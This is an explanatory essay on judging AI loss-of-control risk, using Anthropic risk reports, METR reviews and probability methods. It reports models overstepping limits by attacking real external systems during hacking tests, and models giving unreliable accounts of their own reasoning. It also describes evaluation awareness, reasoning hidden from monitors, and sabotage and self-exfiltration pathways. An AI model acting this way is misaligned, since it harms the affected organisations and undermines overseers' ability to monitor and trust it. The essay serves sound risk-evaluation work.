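# Combining Mixed Evidence into Judgements of Loss-of-Control Risk at AI Labs

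## What evaluators judge and what they are given

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way of regaining it. This is roughly the definition in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries. People might lose control by handing over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back, or because AI systems actively work against the measures that contain them. The size of the risk depends on a system's capabilities, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, breaking into other computers or doing AI research. It also depends on the system's propensity to use those capabilities against its developers' wishes, meaning how often it would do so.

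Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, which found that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest probability but worry because the harm would be so large. There are few methods for narrowing this disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was giving personal views, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra added that companies' claims about this are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

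### Who does the judging

AI companies are the first to judge the risk from their own models. A risk report is a company's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early example in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They examined nine pathways by which the model's actions could do so, such as copying itself out of the company's computers or poisoning the training data of its successors. They judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because they were only estimating the risk, and the term might imply that the company had shown it to be below a limit fixed in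 advance.

Anthropic has since published further reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in that report.

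An evaluator is a person or body, usually outside the company, that judges the risk from the company's models and practices. METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but recorded three significant disagreements with the reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 argument about models that automate research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to Anthropic, two government evaluators, the American and British AI institutes (CAISI and AISI), have had access to its systems at various stages of development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also works with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays,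 although it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

Evaluators' access to information has changed a good deal. For its 2025 review, METR used documents, written answers and calls with staff, under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic see the text before publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October 2026, drew only on the company's report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but did not do so.

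Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like access". It explained that it could not make all its safety information public but could let outsiders examine it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with tools similar to those of its in-house risk teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them. The company compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators.

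METR's team published its first findings in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Outside readers cannot trace much of how METR reached these conclusions.

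### Four kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence evaluators use falls into four kinds. The most direct is the transcript, the record of what a model was told, reasoned, wrote and did in one session. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four sessions in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet. The transcripts show the commands the model issued and the systems it entered, but readers have to infer what the model believed about its situation. That inference matters because a model that believed its target was simulated has shown much less about its propensities than one that noticed the target was real and continued.

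The model's written reasoning helps somewhat with that inference. METR objected in 2025 that a model might learn during training not to write down its reasoning about misaligned goals, in which case a transcript with no sign of such goals would be only weak reassurance.

The findings also depend on which transcripts anyone reads. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a batch that also had internet access, which contained the fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic found no further case of similar or worse severity. The search was substantial, but this result is still an inference that relies on the scan flagging the right sessions and on Claude correctly identifying incidents in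 them.

Interviews with staff can reveal things that no log contains, such as whether people follow a procedure or privately doubt a test. In its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide a capability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, as a check on them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time of writing, METR had managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR directly observed what one employee believed and was willing to say. It had to infer whether the belief was correct and whether colleagues shared it, and a single interview is weak evidence for either.

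A control description is a company's account of the safeguards around its models, such as monitoring and limits on access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers, programs that check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block prohibited hacking work. It also says that outside testers of hacking ability, and some early partners, use models with these safeguards reduced. An evaluator who has only the description must infer whether the safeguard is running, whether it runs everywhere it should, and whether it would stop a capable model. The second inference can be badly wrong. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

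A written account can also be wrong without anyone meaning to mislead. One item on METR's 2025 checklist concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of it, which would weaken any monitor that reads the reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

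Benchmark results are scores on a fixed set of tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. These scores record performance under test conditions, but to judge risk, evaluators usually need an upper limit on what the model could do if it or its users tried harder. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that very expensive supporting software, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, could raise that limit and make the same model reliable on many hour-long tasks. It did not think this made the model dangerous, because the method was impractical and sabotage would require far more ability than hour-long tasks do. Irene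 Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face made a similar point in October 2026, when EconoTimes reported her saying that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also weakens tests of behaviour. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

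### Degrees of belief

An evaluator who turns such material into a verdict has to assign a probability, at least implicitly, to something that will happen once or not at all. That probability is a degree of belief. A doctor who gives a lump a 10% chance of being malignant is describing their own knowledge, since the lump either is or isn't malignant already. The 10% means that the doctor should be indifferent between winning a prize if the lump is malignant and winning the same prize if a ticket drawn at random from a hundred is one of ten winners.

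Odds express the same belief by dividing the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds are useful for small risks. Raising a probability by one percentage point barely changes the odds if it starts at 50%, but slightly more than doubles them if it starts at 1%.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Calibration is valuable, but forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. For example, if it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance on 20 of the days, 18 of which are wet, and a 15% chance on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. These forecasts are equally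 well calibrated but far more informative, because they help distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, an evaluator who gave every model the same low risk estimate could be well calibrated yet unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

### A catastrophe with no record

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, but nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe of the kind these verdicts concern. Evaluators therefore have no observed frequency to consult, and months without a catastrophe do little to show who judged well. Suppose a worried evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% in each half-year, a relaxed one puts it at 0.01%, and each half-year is independent of the others. The worried evaluator's estimate implies a probability of 0.99⁵, about 95%, that five half-years pass without a catastrophe, and the relaxed evaluator's implies 0.9999⁵, about 99.95%. Five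 half-years without a catastrophe would thus favour the relaxed evaluator by a factor of only 1.05. Reaching a factor of ten would take about 231 half-years, or 115 years.

A period without incidents is still some evidence of safety. In its March 2026 review of the case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its verdict of very low risk if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That seems fair, because such a record is strong evidence that a model doesn't cause obvious trouble straight away, though much weaker evidence against harm that is rare or that a model would put off until it had a better opportunity.

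Officials in other fields also have to judge risks before there is a long record of accidents to consult. A regulator must decide whether to license a new type of reactor before it has an accident history, and officials near a restless volcano have no data from a long series of identical volcanoes. They do have partial data, such as failure rates for pumps or the history of eruptions elsewhere, and experts who know how to interpret it. An informal meeting is a poor way to collect those experts' judgements, because senior people sway the rest, people mean different things by "unlikely", and nobody can check afterwards who said what. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure that asks each expert the same precise question and records the answers as probabilities. Song and colleagues list methods of this general type among the tools for assessing risks that have not yet occurred, including the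 Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. They note that nuclear safety and aircraft flight control often use such structured techniques, but that AI risk assessment did not yet use them widely as of 2025.

The experts' judgements still can't be checked against the catastrophe itself. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical Model addresses this by testing the experts on other questions from their field, whose answers are known to the people running the test but not to the experts, and giving more weight to those who do well.

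## What a risk verdict has to state

To check in 2032 whether Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment "low" in August 2026, someone would need to know which harms count, by what date, from which models and uses, with which safeguards running, and how probable Anthropic thought the harms were. If a verdict leaves one of these out, its author can usually interpret it to fit whatever happened.

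### The event, the period and the conditions

The event is the hardest part of a risk verdict to state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic addressed sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. It prioritised sabotage that could greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. If the chance had been 2%, an act that raised it to 3% would qualify. Nobody could observe that change, even years later, so nobody could score a forecast of it.

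People also use "catastrophe" for very different things. Anthropic means harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is far lower: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The same model could easily pose a low risk of catastrophe in Anthropic's sense and a substantial risk in California's.

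By August the quantity had changed too. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company now defined risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a reader who sees only the product can't recover the probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

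A verdict needs to state when the period in which the model acts ends, and the deadline for the harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states the first date clearly, covering AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The second date might be much later, because a model that poisoned its successor's training data this month might do no visible damage for years.

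The conditions a verdict assumes matter at least as much. In February Anthropic wrote that it would consider sabotage with a major impact very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed their output closely. It would consider the same impact highly plausible if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. A verdict reached under the first set of conditions is therefore almost no guide to the risk under the second. A verdict that assumed a safeguard was running doesn't apply if the safeguard was off, as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were on contractor chats.

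Anthropic also distinguishes marginal risk, the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can be small just because competitors' systems are equally dangerous, so a verdict of "low" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of risk is low.

### A testable version of "low"

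Here is one way to rewrite the August verdict. The numbers are illustrative.

> Given the monitoring and access limits in force on 15 July 2026, there is a 0.4% chance (range 0.1% to 3%) that Mythos 5 or Model 2 will act against its developers' intentions between that date and 15 January 2027, and that this will be a main cause of an event that kills more than a million people before 2032. There is a 2% chance that, in the same six months, a copy of either model will run for a day or longer on computers where nobody authorised it to run.

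Anthropic's August analysis centred on Mythos 5 and Model 2, which the company uses only internally. The first sentence, about the catastrophe itself, leaves out a bloodless seizure of power, which would surely count as destabilising global systems, so a complete verdict would need a second event to cover that. It would also need a panel, named in advance, to decide what counts as a "main cause".

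The second sentence is there because the first will almost certainly never produce a useful score. An unauthorised copy is much more likely, and investigators could establish whether it had happened, provided they detected it. One such forecast proves little, but if an evaluator made 50 separate forecasts of 2%, about one of the events should happen, and five would suggest that the evaluator had underestimated the risk. If Anthropic removed the monitoring in October, the forecast would lapse and nobody should score it.

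### How people read "unlikely"

People can take the same verbal estimate to mean very different odds. In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, was startled. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ran from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed when they approved the sentence.

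Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed numerical range. "Almost certainly not", for example, would mean a probability of about 7%, give or take 5 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a similar scale, on which "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" one below 10%.

Publishing a scale that defines probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed 223 people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. People tended to give numbers closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had its definitions to hand. Their answers were closer to the intended values when the sentence gave the numerical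 range beside the word. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

These people were mostly members of the public. Regulators might do better, though Kent's colleagues were professionals. Official scales also conflict. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, so they would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the climate panel would call it only "unlikely". Adam Harris and Adam Corner also found in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011) that people attach higher numbers to the same phrase when the outcome is worse.

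In the August report, Anthropic relies heavily on such words, describing its claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that is widespread in a model but unknown to the company. thezvi disagrees, but concedes that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely". Another reader could take "somewhat likely" to mean 70%.

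A more basic problem for catastrophes is that the lowest category on the climate panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. A 1 in 200 chance of losing control of an AI system would get the same label as a 1 in 200,000 chance, although most people would want to act very differently on them. Much of the disagreement about what counts as "low" could be about probabilities below 1%.

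### Objections to numbers

The most common objection to giving a numerical probability is false precision. If an evaluator writes 0.4%, readers may suppose that somebody measured it, when it is a judgement that could easily have come out as 0.2% or 1%. This is a real danger, but it is mainly a reason to give a range and explain where it came from. An evaluator may find it more embarrassing to write "somewhere between 0.01% and 5%" than "low", but the range shows readers how uncertain the judgement is.

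Replacing numerical probabilities with words can also make judgements less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and rounded the numbers into the coarser categories that common verbal expressions represent. Accuracy consistently fell, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. However, those forecasts were about events that soon either happened or didn't, and they can't show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe from a 0.3% one.

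Numbers can also anchor people, which means that people's later estimates shift towards a number they have seen. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A company's published 0.1% would presumably influence an evaluator more than the wheel influenced those people, because it carries some authority. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down their own estimate before they read the company's. This is worth doing even when the company states the risk in words, since "very low" can also anchor.

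The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer. If a company publishes a 1% chance of mass death, future plaintiffs can use the estimate against it, so its lawyers will press for a smaller number or for none. Using words gives only limited protection, because "low but not negligible" also shows that the company knew of the risk. Companies still have an incentive to understate the number, and a number that lawyers have pushed down is worse than an honest adjective. The company could instead give its figures to the evaluator in confidence, and the evaluator could publish a number of its own. Legislators could also protect estimates made in good faith.

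### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's verdicts during 2026 show how imprecise a verbal rating can be. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In an April update for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, it changed the rating to "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August to "low". The ratings clearly rose, but the risk could have doubled over those months or grown a hundredfold.

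Even the order of the ratings is less firm than it looks. The February summary rated three of four risks "very low", some with the qualifier "but not negligible", and the fourth "low", and Anthropic then described all four together as "low". Between February and August, Anthropic also changed the models under assessment, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and Model 2, and broadened its definition of the threat from sabotage to misalignment, so the February and August verdicts cover different things.

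The reasons for the change are also unclear. Anthropic attributed it mainly to a general increase in uncertainty and noted that its existing argument could plausibly still support "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* instead reported that the company had cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Both explanations could be true, since incidents can make a company less certain, but they would change a numerical estimate in different ways that the label "low" does not distinguish. If an incident shows that models misbehave more than anyone thought, the whole range should move up, say from 0.01%–0.1% to 0.1%–1%. If the company has only become less certain, the top of the range can rise while the bottom stays where it was, giving 0.01%–1%.

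thezvi thinks that "low" was the right word whatever the reason. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants in a model, is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it must be at least "low" as well. If Anthropic used the word consistently, this is simply correct, and it is awkward for the suggestion that the same argument could have supported "very low".

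### What uncertainty does to an estimate

Should being less sure of an estimate make the estimate higher? For small risks it often should. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument that a risk is tiny gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The overall probability has to include the chance that it is flawed:

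P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident in a company's argument and thinks the risk is 0.1% if the argument holds and 3% if it fails. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.39%. This is the 0.4% in the rewritten verdict, whose range runs from 0.1% to 3%. More than three quarters of the risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong. If the argument implied a risk of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the total would fall only to about 0.31%.

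Uncertainty about a small probability is lopsided because the true figure can be much further above the estimate than below it. If the estimate is 0.1% and the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher (1%) or ten times lower (0.01%), the average of those two figures is about 0.5%.

But an evaluator shouldn't add a margin whenever they feel unsure. If the 0.39% already includes the chance of a flawed argument, raising it again for the same doubt counts the doubt twice. They should raise it if they have reason to think a flaw is more likely than before, or that its consequences would be worse. Losing a test can be such a reason. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register improvements in capability. An evaluator who had relied on those tests for reassurance should move their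 estimate back towards what it would have been without them.

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was probably in the right direction, but we can't tell from those words alone whether it was large enough.

### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the argument

An evaluator can agree that a risk is low while thinking that the company has failed to show it, and can also doubt that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. METR has been careful to keep these judgements separate.

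In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, METR judged the verdict separately from the argument for it. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It assessed the argument under headings for the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis, and found several subclaims weak without further experiments. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for misaligned behaviour. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. On automated research, METR also accepted the "very low" verdict but found it inadequately supported.

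The review of October 2026 goes furthest. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would therefore have had reason to be more reassured than METR was.

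Saying only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit the reasons for the verdict. If the risk is low because a model is well aligned and closely monitored, the verdict might still hold for a moderately more capable successor. But if the risk is low because the model can't yet do much harm, each new model puts the verdict in doubt. METR suspected that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. That suspicion isn't about evading oversight, but it is a reason to expect capabilities to keep growing quickly. A verdict that relies on limited capability should therefore name the capability and lapse when a new model exceeds that limit.

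## How much each kind of evidence should move a judgement

Once a verdict names a definite event, an evaluator can work out how far a piece of evidence should move the event's probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developers' work if it had a good opportunity. A test then gives the model one, and the model takes it. How far the evaluator should update depends on two further probabilities. The first is how likely this result was if the model is dangerous in that way. The second is how likely it was if the model is not, since it might, for example, have misread its instructions. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. If the evaluator puts them at 30% and 3%, the ratio is 10.

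The update is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The failed test multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If the model had passed the test, the ratio would have been 70% divided by 97%, or 0.72, and the probability would have fallen only to about 7%. A pass moves the estimate so little because even a dangerous model would usually have passed.

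Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking or secret it is. METR reported in November that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Such secret evidence may change a careful evaluator's judgement less than outsiders imagine.

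Evaluators also need to decide beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way Claude Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave to count against the claim that it had no dangerous goals. Without such a standard, one reader can treat a few instances of cheating as reassuringly minor while another treats them as a warning, and no one can show that either is wrong.

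The 30% and 3% above are invented, and in practice evaluators have to guess most figures like these. For transcripts, some simple statistics can narrow the guess.

### Transcripts

Suppose evaluators search the transcripts of n independent runs and find no bad event. If bad events happen in a share p of runs, and the detector (a person or a program) catches a share s of them, then each run has a probability p × s of producing a bad event that the evaluators see. The probability that they see none is (1 − ps)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nps). This drops to 5% when nps is about 3. So the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that a clean search leaves reasonably open, is

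p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If a detector that catches half of all bad events finds none in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on their rate is 0.06%. If the detector catches only 1 in 100, the same result gives a bound of 3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, with a perfect detector, 299 clean runs are enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

It is therefore worth measuring s, which evaluators can do by running the detector on transcripts they already know to be bad. Anthropic did this with the session in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking test. One of its monitors flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it read the record without the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it read the reasoning too. These are shares of actions within one session, so they aren't quite s, but they show how much detection can depend on what the monitor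 reads. Detection also depends on the behaviour. A monitor may catch nearly all crude misbehaviour but very little careful misbehaviour, which is also the kind evaluators have the fewest examples of to test it on.

Auditors who skim a large sample might easily overlook one odd transcript but notice ten similar ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that an audit finds every new type of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. For one type of misbehaviour, this raises the bound on its rate from 3/n to about 15.7/n, or 0.16% for 10,000 runs. The assumption is more believable than assuming perfect detection, though a model that hid its misbehaviour well could presumably hide ten instances as easily as one.

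The formula also requires the runs to be independent. If evaluators run each of 100 tasks 100 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing on the same task, they have closer to 100 independent runs than 10,000. With s at 0.5, the bound would then be about 6% instead of 0.06%. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents were not fully independent either, since four were runs of the same test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

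### The 2026 searches

Anthropic started looking for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the first search two days later and found three of the four incidents the next day. The earliest of the three dated from April. Nobody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests had known that the model could reach the internet, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

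The quiet months before July were almost no evidence of safety, because s was close to zero. thezvi made this point against Anthropic's August risk report, which relied partly on the idea that the company's monitoring would reveal a model that had gone badly wrong. Anthropic had not noticed real attacks until another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

The first search missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out the batch of transcripts containing it. The evaluator should therefore calculate s by multiplying the share of relevant transcripts that the search covers by the share of bad events that it recognises in them. When Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, it mostly increased the first share.

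The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a little evidence about s, the share of such incidents it would recognise. A search that recognised only half of them would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, so s was probably higher than a half for incidents like these. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, and an incident that looked quite different could have had a much lower chance of being found.

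If s were a half, the formula would put the rate of further incidents below about 1 in 80 million transcripts. That figure is nearly useless for predicting what the model would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. Only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed even superficial signs of internet access, and in most of the rest the model probably had no way to attack a real system.

### Searching the right situations

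A much smaller sample can be far more informative if it comes from the right situations. The British AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise it gave Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 runs would have had a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

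Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its own audits before release. The company acknowledged that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It said that building tests that represent real use is an unsolved research problem.

The situations that matter most for loss of control may be much rarer than hacking exercises. Suppose that one session in 100,000 gives a model a real chance to sabotage something important. A random sample of 10,000 sessions then has about a 90% chance of containing no such opportunity. Evaluators would do better to select or construct sessions that resemble these opportunities, though they must then judge how close the resemblance is.

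People judging the risk also have to consider types of failure that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run produces a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 12 types of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 runs, that chance is about 0.12%. A large number of types seen only once suggests that there are more still to be found.

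A developer who recalculates this after every batch of tests, and stops as soon as the number looks low, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound that they had corrected for repeated checking. They also extend the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way, and to automatic graders that make mistakes, provided that a more careful grader checks enough of the grades. But a failure that the careful grader can't recognise isn't counted, so the method is better suited to visible failures, such as deleted databases, than to concealed sabotage.

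### When a transcript does show something bad

A bad event in a transcript can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if a harmless model would have done the same thing. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

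Experiments did much to change the company's mind. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded session after editing the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with its attack much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised it.

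Editing a transcript is a good way to get more evidence from it, since the two explanations predict different results from the edited version even if they fit the original equally well. The main weakness is that the edited session is artificial, and the model may notice.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for a model whose stated reasons are so unreliable. Even if a harmless misunderstanding would have produced the same attack half as often as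 misalignment would, the attack still favours misalignment by a likelihood ratio of 2.

### Benchmarks and tests of behaviour

A benchmark of dangerous capability is reassuring when a model fails it. Suppose a model capable enough to be dangerous has a 90% chance of passing, and a less capable one has a 10% chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of dangerous capability, and a failure has a ratio of one ninth. If both kinds of model improve until their chances of passing are 99% and 95%, the test is saturated, and a pass has a ratio of only 1.04. A failure would still be informative, with a ratio of 0.2, but it would be rare.

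Saturation is already a practical problem. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. When tests can no longer set an upper limit on a model's abilities, companies turn to weaker evidence. Anthropic's main evidence for such a limit on Claude Opus 4.6 was a small survey of its staff, which METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model would manage.

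In tests of behaviour, a failure should move a judgement more than a clean result. Kaur calculates how strong the evidence from a clean result is on 520 harmful prompts, the size of a well-known set called AdvBench. The two hypotheses are that the model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000 and that it does so half as often. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 50% belief in the worse hypothesis to 44%. A single failure has a ratio of 1.54 and would raise it to 61%. For behaviour a hundred times rarer, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure still almost doubles them.

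But a failure isn't always stronger evidence than a clean result. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the 520 prompts would cut the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14. Even exactly one failure would favour the better hypothesis, because the worse one predicts about five. For this number of prompts, the clean result becomes the stronger evidence once the worse rate exceeds about 0.13%. So a clean benchmark can be good evidence that a model doesn't often give rude or dangerous answers, but almost no evidence about sabotage it would attempt once in a million sessions.

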